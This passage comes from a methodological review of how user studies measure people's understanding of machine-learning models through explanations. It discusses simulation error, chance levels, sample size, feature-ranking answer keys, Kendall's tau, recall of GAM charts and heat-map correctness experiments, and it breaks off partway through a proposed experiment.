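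Some participants in the forward test also said it was hard to remember what they had learned from the examples by the time they had to make predictions. This might explain why prototypes helped only in the counterfactual test, where people could look at the explanation while answering. Hase and Bansal similarly suggest that prototypes may help only when they appear next to the input. If so, the forward test partly measured memory. Letting participants keep the explained examples in view would reduce the reliance on memory without revealing the answers to the test items.

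Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings didn't predict who would answer correctly. For text, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

### When the output is a number

If a model outputs a price, hardly anyone will predict it exactly, so researchers measure how far off people are. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in all, using a model that predicted apartment prices in New York. In the first two, participants had to guess what the model would predict. For each apartment,

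simulation error = |m − u|

where m is the model's prediction and u is the participant's guess at that prediction.

They varied two things about how the model appeared to participants. It used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The two-feature model with visible weights was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this comes to $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. A participant who guessed $1.2 million had an error of $200,000. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed. The two models' rounded predictions matched on the ten ordinary apartments used to measure simulation error, so any difference between groups on those apartments came from how the model was presented.

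In the first experiment, simulation error was lowest among people who saw two features with visible weights and highest among people who saw eight features with visible weights, who did worse than those who saw no weights. The two-feature group did well partly because the formula stayed on the screen and they could calculate the answer from it. That satisfies Lipton's strict sense of simulatability, but it is weak evidence that people could predict the model's output once the formula was removed.

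Predicting the model more accurately didn't make people better at handling its mistakes. One test item was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom however many bedrooms there are, so it priced this apartment at about $1.5 million, which was far too high. After seeing that price, participants who could see the weights gave estimates closer to it than those who couldn't, so their estimates were worse. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

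The difference disappeared in the third experiment. Participants had estimated every price themselves before they learned that a model existed, which may have led them to notice the odd layout. The fourth experiment tested that idea by adding a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the weights again did worse without the message, but the groups did not differ significantly with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with information, so they missed what was strange about the apartment.

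They also suspected that the prediction task had influenced the later estimates in the first two experiments. Participants' guesses at the model's output were still on the screen when they gave their own price, so people who had predicted the model well were looking at a figure that was too high. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect of visible weights remained when the fourth experiment dropped the prediction task. But the possibility is still a reason to put a prediction test after any task it might affect, or to give the two tasks to different people.

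### Chance level and feedback

With two possible outputs and balanced items, random guessing averages 50%, but individual scores vary. On a 20-item test, about 2% of guessers will get 15 or more right, and about 0.6% will get 16 or more. Baer and colleagues gave 51 people fully correct heat maps. We would expect fewer than one of them to score 16 or more by guessing, but 23 did.

Numerical outputs need a reference point too. For the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment, guessing $1.25 million every time would have missed the model's predictions by about $380,000 on average, while guessing each apartment's actual sale price would have missed them by about $180,000. Guessing the sale price is equivalent to always giving the true label, so a participant needs an average error below about $180,000 to demonstrate knowledge of this particular model.

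Feedback during training helps people learn the task, but researchers should normally stop it before the test begins. Baer and colleagues stopped it, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues revealed the model's prediction after every guess during the test, so participants could keep learning. The ten ordinary apartments appeared in random order, which spreads this learning evenly across the items but doesn't remove it from the scores.

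Feedback also teaches people about the model directly, so a comparison group without explanations is more important. All four groups in Baer and colleagues' experiment saw heat maps, which differed in correctness, so the experiment can show whether a more correct heat map helps, but not how well people would have done with feedback alone.

### Sample size

The number of participants a study needs depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect, how much people's scores vary, and how much risk of error they accept. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there and aim for an 80% chance, called the power, of finding one that is. For two groups of different people, a common rule of thumb is

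participants per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 36 people per group, and a 5-point difference about 144. Adding test items reduces the effect of luck on each person's score, but it can't make up for having few people, because people differ in ability.

Most studies of explanations don't report a power analysis. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies and found that 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 88.1% reported no power analysis. By contrast, Xuan and colleagues assumed a medium-sized effect for an online experiment with six groups and calculated that they needed about 53 people per group, or 318 in all. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues instead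 ran a small pilot and chose a sample large enough to detect a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model. This approach is better where a pilot is possible, because readers can judge whether $50,000 matters, but a "medium" effect means little to them unless they know the spread of the scores.

Small samples also make positive results less reliable. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), which examined experiments in language research, warns that statistically significant improvements found in small samples are likely to exaggerate the true effect or reverse its direction. So LIME's 11-point gain on tabular data may well be an overestimate.

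### Reading a null result

When scores don't rise significantly, the explanation may be useless, or the test may have been unable to detect its benefit. The confidence interval helps distinguish the two. For LIME on text, it runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11, so LIME could be nearly as useful on text as it appeared to be on tables. When Baer and colleagues found no clear difference between heat maps that were 85% and 100% correct, they were careful to call the comparison inconclusive instead of saying that the two worked equally well.

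To claim that an explanation makes no useful difference, researchers should decide in advance what gain would matter and then check that the whole interval is below it. If five points would matter, none of Hase and Bansal's 20 intervals is narrow enough. The first apartment experiment is more informative, with about 250 people in each group. It was large enough to detect a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the two-feature model with visible weights and the eight-feature model with hidden ones, but it found no significant difference.

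Even a narrow interval is weak evidence if the items were too easy or too hard for everyone, or if participants misread the explanation.

Looking at individual scores is also useful, because an average can obscure large gains by a few people. Baer and colleagues found that less correct heat maps reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than lowering everyone's accuracy by a similar amount. If an explanation raises the accuracy of five people out of 50 from 50% to 90% and does nothing for the rest, the average rises by only four points. Most studies would report that as no significant effect, even though five people had learned to predict the model.

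## Tabular data: ranking features and predicting the effect of a change

Predicting an output tests a person's overall knowledge of a model. With tabular data, researchers can also test what the person knows about individual features. They can ask about columns by name, and there are usually few enough columns for people to rank. A researcher can also change only one value in a row and run the new row through the model to see the effect on its output.

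People have expectations about named features, so they may answer from what they already believe about late payments, for example, rather than from what they have learned about the model. Changing one value at a time can produce impossible rows, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history, and the model's output for such a row may be poor evidence of how it treats real applicants. A person can also know which feature is most important without knowing where the model starts approving applicants. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes questions about features as "a coarse inquiry" into the boundary between a model's outputs.

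### Where the answer key comes from

A feature-importance question needs a correct order, and researchers can get one in several ways. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so researchers can rank features by the size of their weights after multiplying each weight by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies. This multiplication is needed because weights depend on units. If income is in dollars, its weight is a thousandth of what it would be in thousands of dollars.

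Permutation importance works for any model. As mlr3book's *Model Interpretation* describes, a researcher randomly shuffles the values in one column and measures how much the model's performance changes. If performance hardly changes, the feature is unimportant. Researchers can also average the absolute SHAP values over many inputs, so that increases and decreases don't cancel out.

These keys can disagree about the same model. Suppose a bank scores applicants with this formula:

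score = 70 − 30 × bankruptcy − 3 × late payments

Bankruptcy is 1 for the 5% of applicants who have been bankrupt and 0 for everyone else. In both groups, half the applicants have no late payments and half have four. The permutation figures below assume that the model's scores were exactly right before the shuffle.

| Answer key | Bankruptcy | Late payments | Most important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 30 | 3 | Bankruptcy |
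| Weight × standard deviation | 6.5 | 6.0 | Bankruptcy |
| Permutation, rise in squared error | 85.5 | 72.0 | Bankruptcy |
| Permutation, rise in absolute error | 2.9 | 6.0 | Late payments |
| Average size of the SHAP value | 2.9 | 6.0 | Late payments |

A participant who answers "late payments" is right by two of these keys and wrong by the other three. The keys are all correct, but they disagree because bankruptcy hurts a few applicants' scores a lot, while late payments shift everyone's score moderately, and squared error gives extra weight to large errors. Researchers should choose the key first and word the question to match it. "Which feature makes the most difference to applicants on average?" fits the SHAP key, while "Which feature could change someone's score the most?" needs a different one.

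*Summarize with Caution* (2022) argues that averaging feature scores may not always be appropriate. In its interviews, machine-learning developers also saw rankings made with other summary statistics. Seeing several rankings made them more aware of the model's complexity, and so less certain that they understood it. A drop in self-rated understanding can therefore be a sign that someone has learned more about the model.

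Sometimes the keys agree on the order but not on how much the features matter. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a model with two features between 0 and 1 that outputs "yes" if

0.45 × first feature + 0.1 × second feature ≥ 0.5

LIME scored the features 0.34 and 0.07, so the first looks nearly five times as important. A method that uses counterfactuals scored them 1.00 and 0.98. The near tie makes sense because the first feature can contribute at most 0.45, and no input gets a "yes" unless the second feature is at least 0.5. All four methods in the example put the same feature first, so the answer to a ranking question would be the same for every method, but the answer to whether the second feature matters much would depend on the method.

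The correct answers also depend on whether the question is about one output or the whole model. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), participants ticked the features they thought important in scenarios about patients. For a local explanation, the correct features were those on the patient's path through the tree. For a global explanation, they were all the features in the tree.

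### Scoring a ranking

Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important features that a participant also puts in their top k. Kendall's tau uses the whole order by checking every pair of features:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

The rank correlation runs from 1 for a perfect ranking to −1 for a reversed one, and random orders average 0. Suppose a model's features, from most to least important, are late payments, debt ratio, credit history and income. These four features form six pairs.

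| Participant's order | Top feature right? | Top-2 overlap | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio, late payments, credit history, income | No | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| Late payments, debt ratio, income, credit history | Yes | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| Late payments, credit history, debt ratio, income | Yes | 1 of 2 | 0.67 |
| Late payments, income, credit history, debt ratio | Yes | 1 of 2 | 0.00 |

Swapping two neighbours anywhere in the list puts one pair out of order, which gives (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. Someone who is wrong about the most important feature can therefore get the same tau as someone who has only mixed up the two least important ones. If applicants need to know what to fix first, whether they can identify the top feature is the better measure. An auditor would care more about the full order, so the person in the last row, who has the other three features backwards, would deserve a low score.

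A single ranking of four features is also easy to get right by luck. A random order puts the correct feature on top one time in four and has a tau of at least 0.67 one time in six. Researchers can reduce the role of luck by asking about more features or more models. They can also ignore pairs of features with nearly equal importance in the key, since swapping them is hardly an error.

Ticking features is easier than ranking them but doesn't record their relative importance. In the decision-tree study, participants ticked features before and after seeing an explanation. The study measured how much their answers changed and how far their final answers were from the model's features. The amount of change means little alone, because someone can move from a right answer to a wrong one.

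### Asking about direction

Researchers usually score marginal-effect questions by the share of directions (up, down or no change) that a participant gets right. In a linear model, a given change to a feature moves the model's output in the same direction for every applicant. In other models, the answer may depend on the applicant and on the size of the change. For example, a decision tree that refuses everyone with more than two late payments will still refuse an applicant whose count drops from five to four, but might approve them if it drops to two. The question therefore has to specify the applicant and the change, and the researcher has to run the changed row through the model to find the answer. The question should also make clear whether the output is a score or a decision, because a score can rise without reaching the threshold for approval.

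A bigger problem is that people can often guess the direction of the effect. Nearly anyone would expect more late payments to lower a credit score. If every feature works the way people expect, someone who has never seen the model can get full marks.

Two studies dealt with this by hiding feature names. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) used a model that sorted Boston apartments into three price classes. In a trial run, participants read their own ideas about labels such as "crime rate" into the explanations, so the researchers renamed the five features F1 to F5. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) kept the names of most of the 15 attributes in a university admissions model, but added three attributes to test comprehension and included a set of questions about unnamed attributes.

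Hiding the feature names stops people from answering from general knowledge, but a bank's customers will see the real names and have to deal with their own expectations. To test explanations meant for such customers, it seems better to keep the names, include some features whose effects go against expectation, and ask the same questions of a group that has seen no explanations.

To account for guessing, Jalali and colleagues also gave 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I do not know". If a question has three options besides "I do not know", guessing at random averages 0 points, the same as choosing "I do not know". With only two, it averages half a point, so people have a reason to guess.

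### Several questions about the same explanations

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four types of explanation with no explanation. The four types were a ranking of features by importance, each feature's contribution to a prediction, similar cases, and counterfactuals. In two experiments, 782 people judged whether defendants would reoffend and 561 people judged whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. For each of 32 cases, participants made their own prediction, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer. Afterwards, they took a quiz on the model that included naming the most and least influential features, stating a feature's marginal effect, and predicting the model's output.

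In a pilot, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about the other subject, and the results depended on this difference. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a follow-up with three experiments, found that when people knew little about the subject, many explanations did not improve their understanding, their awareness of the model's uncertainty or how well their trust matched its accuracy. When they knew more, showing each feature's contribution did best overall, even with a complex model. Prior knowledge alone can't explain this, because the people who saw no explanations had it too. People may need some idea of how a feature should work before they can learn much from its score.

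In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) adapted Wang and Yin's quiz and analysed each kind of question separately. Their 112 participants judged whether people earned over $100,000 a year, with help from a model that used eight features. One group saw only the model's predictions, and two others also saw how confident or accurate it was. A fourth group saw all of this plus SHAP explanations for each case and for the model as a whole. After 12 practice cases and 16 test cases, everyone answered nine multiple-choice questions.

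| What participants had to do | Questions | SHAP group compared with predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most or least influential features overall | 2 | Significantly better |
| Name the most influential feature for one person | 1 | 64.3% right, against 0% |
| Choose a change that would alter the prediction | 2 | Significantly better |
| Predict the model's output | 2 | Significantly better |
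| Say whether a given prediction was correct | 2 | No significant difference |

The third row is the most encouraging. The SHAP charts showed how each feature had affected a prediction, not what would happen if a feature changed, so participants must have worked that out themselves. However, some of the apparently large benefit may come from who was in the SHAP group. People in that group had to answer at least two of three questions about the charts correctly to stay in the study, which would tend to leave more capable or attentive participants. The other groups had no such test.

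The last row shows no benefit, which fits an argument by Chen and colleagues. An explanation usually contains information only about the model, but people also need information about the world to tell whether the model is wrong. Unless they already have relevant knowledge, explanations can't help them spot errors. The result is weak evidence for this argument, because about 28 people in each group answered only two yes-or-no questions, which gives a margin of error of roughly 19 points.

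The SHAP group did much better on most of the quiz than the group that saw only predictions, but it did not rate its understanding significantly higher. Papantonis and Belle suggest that people who saw only predictions assumed the model reasoned as they did.

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) used three of these kinds of question to test how well people understood a system that makes recommendations to groups. Participants had the most trouble with questions about changes. Without an explanation, these took about 113 seconds each, possibly because each one required several predictions in a row, compared with 52 for predicting the output and 37 for spotting errors. Accuracy was highest for spotting errors, but those questions had only two options while the others had at least four, so the raw scores aren't comparable. For example, 60% with two options is a fifth of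 the way from chance to perfect, while 50% with four options is a third of the way.

### Reading the answer off the explanation

The main objection to feature-importance questions is that a person can answer them by naming the longest bar in a chart of feature scores, which shows only that they can read the chart. This objection is decisive against studies that leave the chart on the screen and count the answer as understanding of the model.

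Papantonis and Belle asked their questions at the end, after the cases with charts. They argue that participants could not have answered the question about one person from memory, because the most influential feature varies from person to person. But the 0% score among everyone without SHAP charts suggests another possibility. If the question listed all eight features, about ten of those roughly 84 people should have guessed correctly. None did, so they must have shared an expectation that pointed to a wrong answer. The SHAP group had seen 28 sets of charts, and may have learned from them that a certain feature tends to be the most influential. That would be real knowledge of the model, but it wouldn't show that they could work out what mattered in a new case, and one question isn't enough to tell which they had.

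Jalali and colleagues tested new cases more directly. Their 46 participants, who all had experience in machine learning or data science, studied three apartments that the model had classed as low-price, with either LIME or SHAP explanations. They then saw two more low-price apartments without explanations, chose two features that strongly influenced the classification, and said how particular features affected its probability. The SHAP group scored significantly lower on the apartment about which the model was less confident. Participants had no chart to read the answers from, so the difference reflects how well they applied what they had learned. Later in the study, adding explanations of misclassified apartments and of counterfactuals helped both groups predict the model's output.

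New cases are most informative when a memorised answer would be wrong. In the bankruptcy example, late payments have the largest effect on average, but for someone who has been bankrupt, the SHAP value is −28.5 for bankruptcy and only +6 or −6 for late payments. A test could mix bankrupt and other applicants and ask which feature mattered most for each. A participant who had only memorised "late payments" would give the wrong answer for every bankrupt applicant.

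People can also get the wrong answer when they read it off an explanation. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, showed people a diagram of a decision tree and asked them to name its most important feature. Despite detailed instructions, participants often chose the feature at the root, where the tree first splits, whether or not it was the most important. For example, a tree might first split applicants by whether they are self-employed, then refuse self-employed applicants with more than two late payments and all other applicants with more than three. The number of late payments determines nearly every decision, even though self-employment is at the top of the diagram.

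Questions asked with the explanation in view are still useful. A bank customer will normally have the chart to hand, and taking it away adds a memory test that customers don't face in practice. Asking the same people both kinds of question would help, first about a case with its chart and then about new cases without one. People who do well on the first and badly on the second understood the chart but learned little about the model that they could apply to other cases.

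### Showing people more of the model

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people understand a model better if they can see its workings or try it out. The linear model sorted graduate-school applicants into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. In the "white-box" interfaces, a bar showed how the weighted attributes added up and where the thresholds between decisions were. The "black-box" interfaces did not show this. Each came in a static version and an interactive one in which participants could edit an applicant's attributes and watch the decision change. The 199 participants answered questions about the unnamed attributes, about changes that would alter the decision, and about the decision for a given applicant.

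Seeing the model's workings and trying out changes both improved scores on this quiz. The interactive versions were more effective but took longer, and only they raised people's ratings of their own understanding. Controlling access during a test is especially important with interactive tools, because anyone who can still enter new values can get the answer to a marginal-effect question from the tool without knowing anything about the model.

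Bell and colleagues compared two types of model that are supposed to be easy to interpret with two black-box types, using data about students at risk of failing and about house prices. Participants predicted outputs and named the most important feature for a given student or house. There was no significant difference between the interpretable and black-box models, and the best scores on both tasks came from people who had worked with black-box models, with or without SHAP. Bell and colleagues think extra information sometimes confused people. They also report that SHAP charts helped most when the important features for one case differed from those for the model as a whole.

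These results conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues explained the same model in every condition, so any difference came from the display. Bell and colleagues compared different models, and some models may be easier to predict regardless of what people are shown. Their study is therefore better evidence about which model to choose than about whether to show its workings. With 160 observations in each group, they could also have missed a fairly large difference. If each observation was one right or wrong answer, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 11 percentage points either way.

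More information may also give people more to misinterpret. Bove and colleagues (2022) studied feature scores with added context and tools for exploration, and tested whether people could identify a feature's influence in one case and recognise the scope of an explanation. Xuan, Small and colleagues focused on scope in an experiment with 200 people, reported in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and another about something it left out. The models were a logistic regression and a decision tree, and the explanations were accurate, so any mistake came from how people interpreted them.

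People understood feature-importance charts and pictures of the model's decision boundary better than counterfactuals or diagrams of the model's structure. But they were more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from the charts and pictures, and those who did so were overconfident. Ordinary feature-importance questions would not reveal these unsupported conclusions. To test for them, a quiz could show a chart of only the size of each feature's influence and ask whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, with "I cannot tell from this chart" as the right answer.

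## Comparing a person's account of the model with the model itself

Someone who answers ten questions about a loan model correctly may still be wrong about something the questions didn't cover. They might know that late payments lower the score but wrongly believe that the penalty stops growing after the third one. To measure mental-model faithfulness, researchers ask people to draw or describe everything they believe about how the model works, then measure how far this account is from the real model.

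### Drawing a model from memory

Rong and colleagues list only one study of this kind in their survey. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) asked people to memorise and then redraw charts of a model that predicted Boston house prices from 12 features.

They started from a generalized additive model, or GAM, which calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up:

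price = base price + f₁(feature 1) + f₂(feature 2) + … + f₁₂(feature 12)

Each f is a curve. One shows how the predicted price changes with the number of students per teacher in local schools. In a model like this, a feature's contribution never depends on the other features, so someone who knew the base price and could redraw all 12 curves would know everything about how the model makes predictions.

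Twelve wavy curves are a lot to take in, so Abdul and colleagues looked for simpler versions. They measured mental load by counting "visual chunks", the sections between a curve's turning points. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. They then trained many versions of the model, simplifying each in up to three ways:

- They removed the features that said least about the price.
- They replaced nearly straight curves with a single multiplier and put all the multipliers in one bar chart. In an earlier experiment with 305 people, a feature took less time to read in this form than as a straight line in its own graph.
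- They smoothed the remaining curves by penalising changes of slope during training.

From these versions they chose one, called COGAM, that was about as accurate as the full GAM and about as easy to read as a sparse linear model. A sparse linear model leaves out the less important features and gives each remaining one a single multiplier. Each participant saw charts of one of these three models.

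Of 1,858 people who attempted the study, only 398 passed a test of chart reading, so the results apply to people unusually good with charts. Participants studied their charts for as long as they liked, knowing they would have to answer questions without them. They then drew the curves on empty graphs and set a slider for each multiplier. To avoid tiring people, the researchers asked about only four features. Participants also matched unlabelled charts to feature names. Finally, they got the charts back and answered questions about how much the price would change if a feature moved from one value to another.

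### Scoring the drawings

Abdul and colleagues turned each person's answers back into a working model. They fitted a smooth curve through each drawn line and used the slider settings as multipliers. They ran the result on houses that they had kept out of the training data, using only the features the person had recalled, and compared its predictions with those that the displayed model made from the same features. The score is

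R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between the two sets of predictions) ÷ (sum of squared differences between the displayed model's predictions and their average)

A perfect match scores 1. To see how other answers would score, suppose a loan model subtracts 3 points for each late payment, and participants draw this effect relative to the average applicant.

| What the participant draws | R² |
|---|---|
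| 3 points off per late payment | 1 |
| 2 points off per late payment | 0.89 |
| No effect | 0 |
| 6 points off per late payment | 0 |
| The right slope, but the whole line one standard deviation too high | 0 |
| 3 points added per late payment | −3 |

Someone who believes late payments count double gets the same score as someone who believes they don't count at all. If it matters whether people know the direction of an effect, researchers should score direction separately. R² also has no lower limit, so a few people who draw lines that slope the wrong way can pull down the group's average. Reporting the median as well would show whether this had happened.

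Abdul and colleagues call this score recall reconstruction. They also define recall faithfulness, which compares the person's predictions with the actual prices instead of the model's. This seems to be the wrong comparison for measuring understanding of the model, because someone who ignored the charts could score well by knowing the Boston housing market, and someone who remembered the model perfectly would lose marks wherever the model was wrong.

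Comparing people's drawings with the displayed model works in this study because the charts showed the model itself. If the charts had shown a simplified approximation of a neural network, the researchers would have needed to compare the drawings with the network's predictions.

### The easiest model to remember was the hardest to use

People read the sparse linear model and COGAM equally fast and recalled them equally well. They took longer to read the full GAM and recalled it less accurately. On the questions about changes, however, people with the full GAM made the smallest errors relative to the model's answers, followed by those with COGAM and then the sparse linear model. Nearly everyone could match charts to feature names, with an average of 3.16 out of four correct and no significant difference between groups.

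The recall result partly reflects how much people had to remember, since a multiplier is one number and a curve has a shape, a height and several turning points. The researchers also scored each person against the model that person had seen, so a high score for the sparse linear model means people remembered a cruder model well.

Participants could see the charts while answering the questions about changes, so these questions tested how well they could use the charts. With a curve, they could find the effect of a change by reading off two heights, but with a multiplier they had to calculate it, and one participant complained of "doing a large portion of the math". The difference between the models may therefore come mostly from how easy the charts were to use. Asking the same questions before showing the charts again would have shown what people could work out from their own picture of the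 model.

The study also had no group that drew the curves without seeing any charts. Most people would guess that crime lowers house prices, so comparing scores with those of a group that only guessed would show how much the charts had added.

### Scoring an account in words

Drawing a curve for each feature works when the features have separate effects. If a late payment matters only for applicants who also have high debts, separate curves can't show this, and people have to describe the model in some other way. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) warns that people may not be able to express everything they understand, or express it well, but argues that they can describe a system if a task guides them through it. For a loan model, a researcher could first ask people to list the features it uses, then ask for the direction of each effect, the point at which the decision changes, and finally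 any features that matter only in combination.

Suppose the model refuses anyone with more than two late payments or a past bankruptcy, and a participant writes, "It turns down people with lots of late payments or a low income." Researchers have scored answers like this in at least four ways.

Baer and colleagues sorted answers into three categories: correct, incorrect, or naming no pattern. This works for a model with one simple rule, but the answer above is half right and would have to be counted as either correct or incorrect.

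In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) rated how well 1,250 people's descriptions matched the algorithm they had been watching, on a scale from 0 (no real match) to 3 (a complete match). The answer above might get a 1.

*Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) used a weighted list of ideas to score participants' understanding of a game-playing agent. The person who had built the agent chose the ideas that participants should have grasped, including the agent's flaws. Correct ideas had positive weights and incorrect ones had negative weights. If every weight were one point, the answer above would gain a point for late payments and lose one for income, so it would score zero, the same as a blank answer. Reporting correct and incorrect ideas separately avoids this.

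One way to test a person's account of a model is to use it to make predictions. *Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997) reviews experiments in which people learn to tell whether strings of letters follow hidden rules. In one by Mathews and colleagues, participants gave instructions for doing this, and untrained partners tried to follow a transcript. The partners did better than chance but always worse than the participants who had instructed them. To avoid depending on the partners' abilities, Dienes, Broadbent and Berry applied people's stated rules directly. The rules would have scored 53%, while the people who stated them had scored 63%.

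The last method is the closest equivalent in words to what Abdul and colleagues did with drawings. It also gives the account a score that researchers can compare directly with the person's predictions. But the account must be precise, because nobody can apply "lots of late payments" without knowing how many that means. The great majority of Popowski and colleagues' participants who named several features didn't say how the algorithm combined them. A follow-up question such as "How many is too many?" would help, as long as it doesn't suggest an answer.

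Methods that rely on judgement need at least two people to mark the answers independently. Baer and colleagues' two coders initially agreed on 173 of 200 answers, or 86.5%. Most answers were incorrect, however, so two people assigning categories in those proportions at random would have agreed about 47% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.865 − 0.47) ÷ (1 − 0.47) ≈ 0.745

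The coders then discussed the other 27 answers until they agreed. Hiding participants' prediction scores from coders is also sensible, because coders might read a vague answer more generously if they know that the person predicted well.

### Predicting from partly incorrect heat maps

Baer and colleagues collected both predictions and descriptions from 200 people, and varied how correct the explanations were. They built each curve by adding a peak or valley to a line that wandered randomly. The added peak or valley took up 15% of the curve's length and could be anywhere. The line already had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants needed the heat map to tell which one counted.

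The researchers simulated an AI that classified a peak as class A and a valley as class B, so they could set the correctness of its explanation maps exactly. With a real model, they could only have estimated it. They made the maps less correct by shifting the highlighted stretch left or right until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the peak or valley. The maps otherwise looked the same.

| Correctness of the heat map | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern | Named a wrong one | Named none |
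|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Compared with fully correct maps, accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% correctness (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2) and 16.5 points lower at 55% (9.0 to 24.0). Accuracy also fell significantly, by 8.1 points, between 85% and 70% correctness. It was 6.6 points lower at 85% correctness than at 100%, but the confidence interval runs from a 14.8-point loss to a 1.7-point gain, so the drop could be large or nonexistent.

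Accuracy did not fall significantly between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a fall of ten points or more. They take this as a sign of a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which making an explanation worse does little further harm. The pattern fits that idea, but accuracy at 70% was already so close to guessing that it could not have fallen much further. An easier task, in which people still scored well at 70%, would test the idea better.

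The standard deviations shrank because fewer people predicted well. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than 15 of the 20 test curves right. By the seventh practice curve, the average for the group with fully correct maps was clearly above chance, while the other three groups' averages never rose clearly above chance during practice.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell less sharply. The share who agreed that they understood how the AI worked was 59% with fully correct maps, 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%. The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy in the group with fully correct maps (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question), but in the other groups most correlations were close to zero.

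The study had no group without a heat map, so it's unclear whether a map that is 55% correct draws people's attention away from the real peak or is just too vague to help. Real explanation methods also make other mistakes, such as highlighting several unrelated places at once, and these may affect people differently.

### Predicting well and describing the wrong pattern

Of the 23 people who got at least 16 curves right with fully correct heat maps, 11 didn't name the peaks and valleys. Nine of them named something else and two named no pattern. Baer and colleagues suggest that these people may have learned to use the heat maps without knowing the rule, or may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words.

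Some evidence supports the second explanation. Dienes and Berry describe free report as a relatively insensitive measure, and people often reveal more when asked in another way. In an experiment they review, by Dulany and colleagues, participants marked the part of each letter string that made it right or wrong. The marks accounted for how well people classified the strings, so people could point to what they knew. A single open question about an abstract curve may miss much of this kind of knowledge.

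But this explanation fits the two people who named no pattern better than the nine who named a wrong one. Someone who can't find the words for a peak might say "the shape" or give up, but they have less reason to describe a different feature.

Popowski and colleagues' experiment suggests a third possibility, that some people can predict an algorithm's output well without describing the algorithm accurately. Without being given explanations, participants saw social media posts ranked by one of 25 hidden algorithms, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. People whose description of the algorithm matched it completely were right 97.5% of the time, and those whose description didn't match at all were right 55% of the time. Yet 8% of all participants scored 80% or more with a description that matched weakly or not at all.

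Many of these people seem to have used a wrong rule that usually gave the right answer. When the algorithm ranked posts by likes, ranking them by replies, retweets or views would have put every pair the researchers compared in the same order. One participant put shorter posts first and scored 87%. She described her rule accurately, but the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views.

The same thing could have happened with the curves. A peak raises the highlighted part of the line and makes it climb at the start. Someone who chose class A whenever the highlighted part was high or began by rising would probably have been right fairly often. If they then wrote that the AI looked at upward trends, the coders would have marked the answer as incorrect, even though the person had truthfully reported their own rule. This seems likely to explain at least some of the nine.

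Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, identified this problem in psychology experiments that claimed to show unconscious learning. They set two conditions for concluding that people don't know what they have learned. The researcher must ask about the information people used, which may differ from the rule the researcher had in mind. The questions must also be sensitive enough to detect everything people consciously know. A single open question marked against one correct rule meets neither condition.

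### A test that would separate the explanations

Researchers could start by applying each person's stated rule to the 20 curves that person saw, as Dienes, Broadbent and Berry did with letter strings. Baer and colleagues have published their data and the code that generated the curves, so others could do this without new participants, at least for answers that are precise enough. A rule such as "the highlighted part is high" could explain a good score if it gives the right answer for 17 of the 20 curves, but if it does so for only 11, a person who scored well must have been using something else.

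A new experiment could settle more. It would keep the same training and then proceed in this order:

1. Participants predict the AI's answer for 20 ordinary curves, mixed with 20 on which the real rule and the most common wrong rules disagree. One of these might have a valley in a stretch that is much higher than the rest of the curve. People who go by height would answer A, and people who go by shape would answer B.
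2. They describe the AI's rule in their own words.
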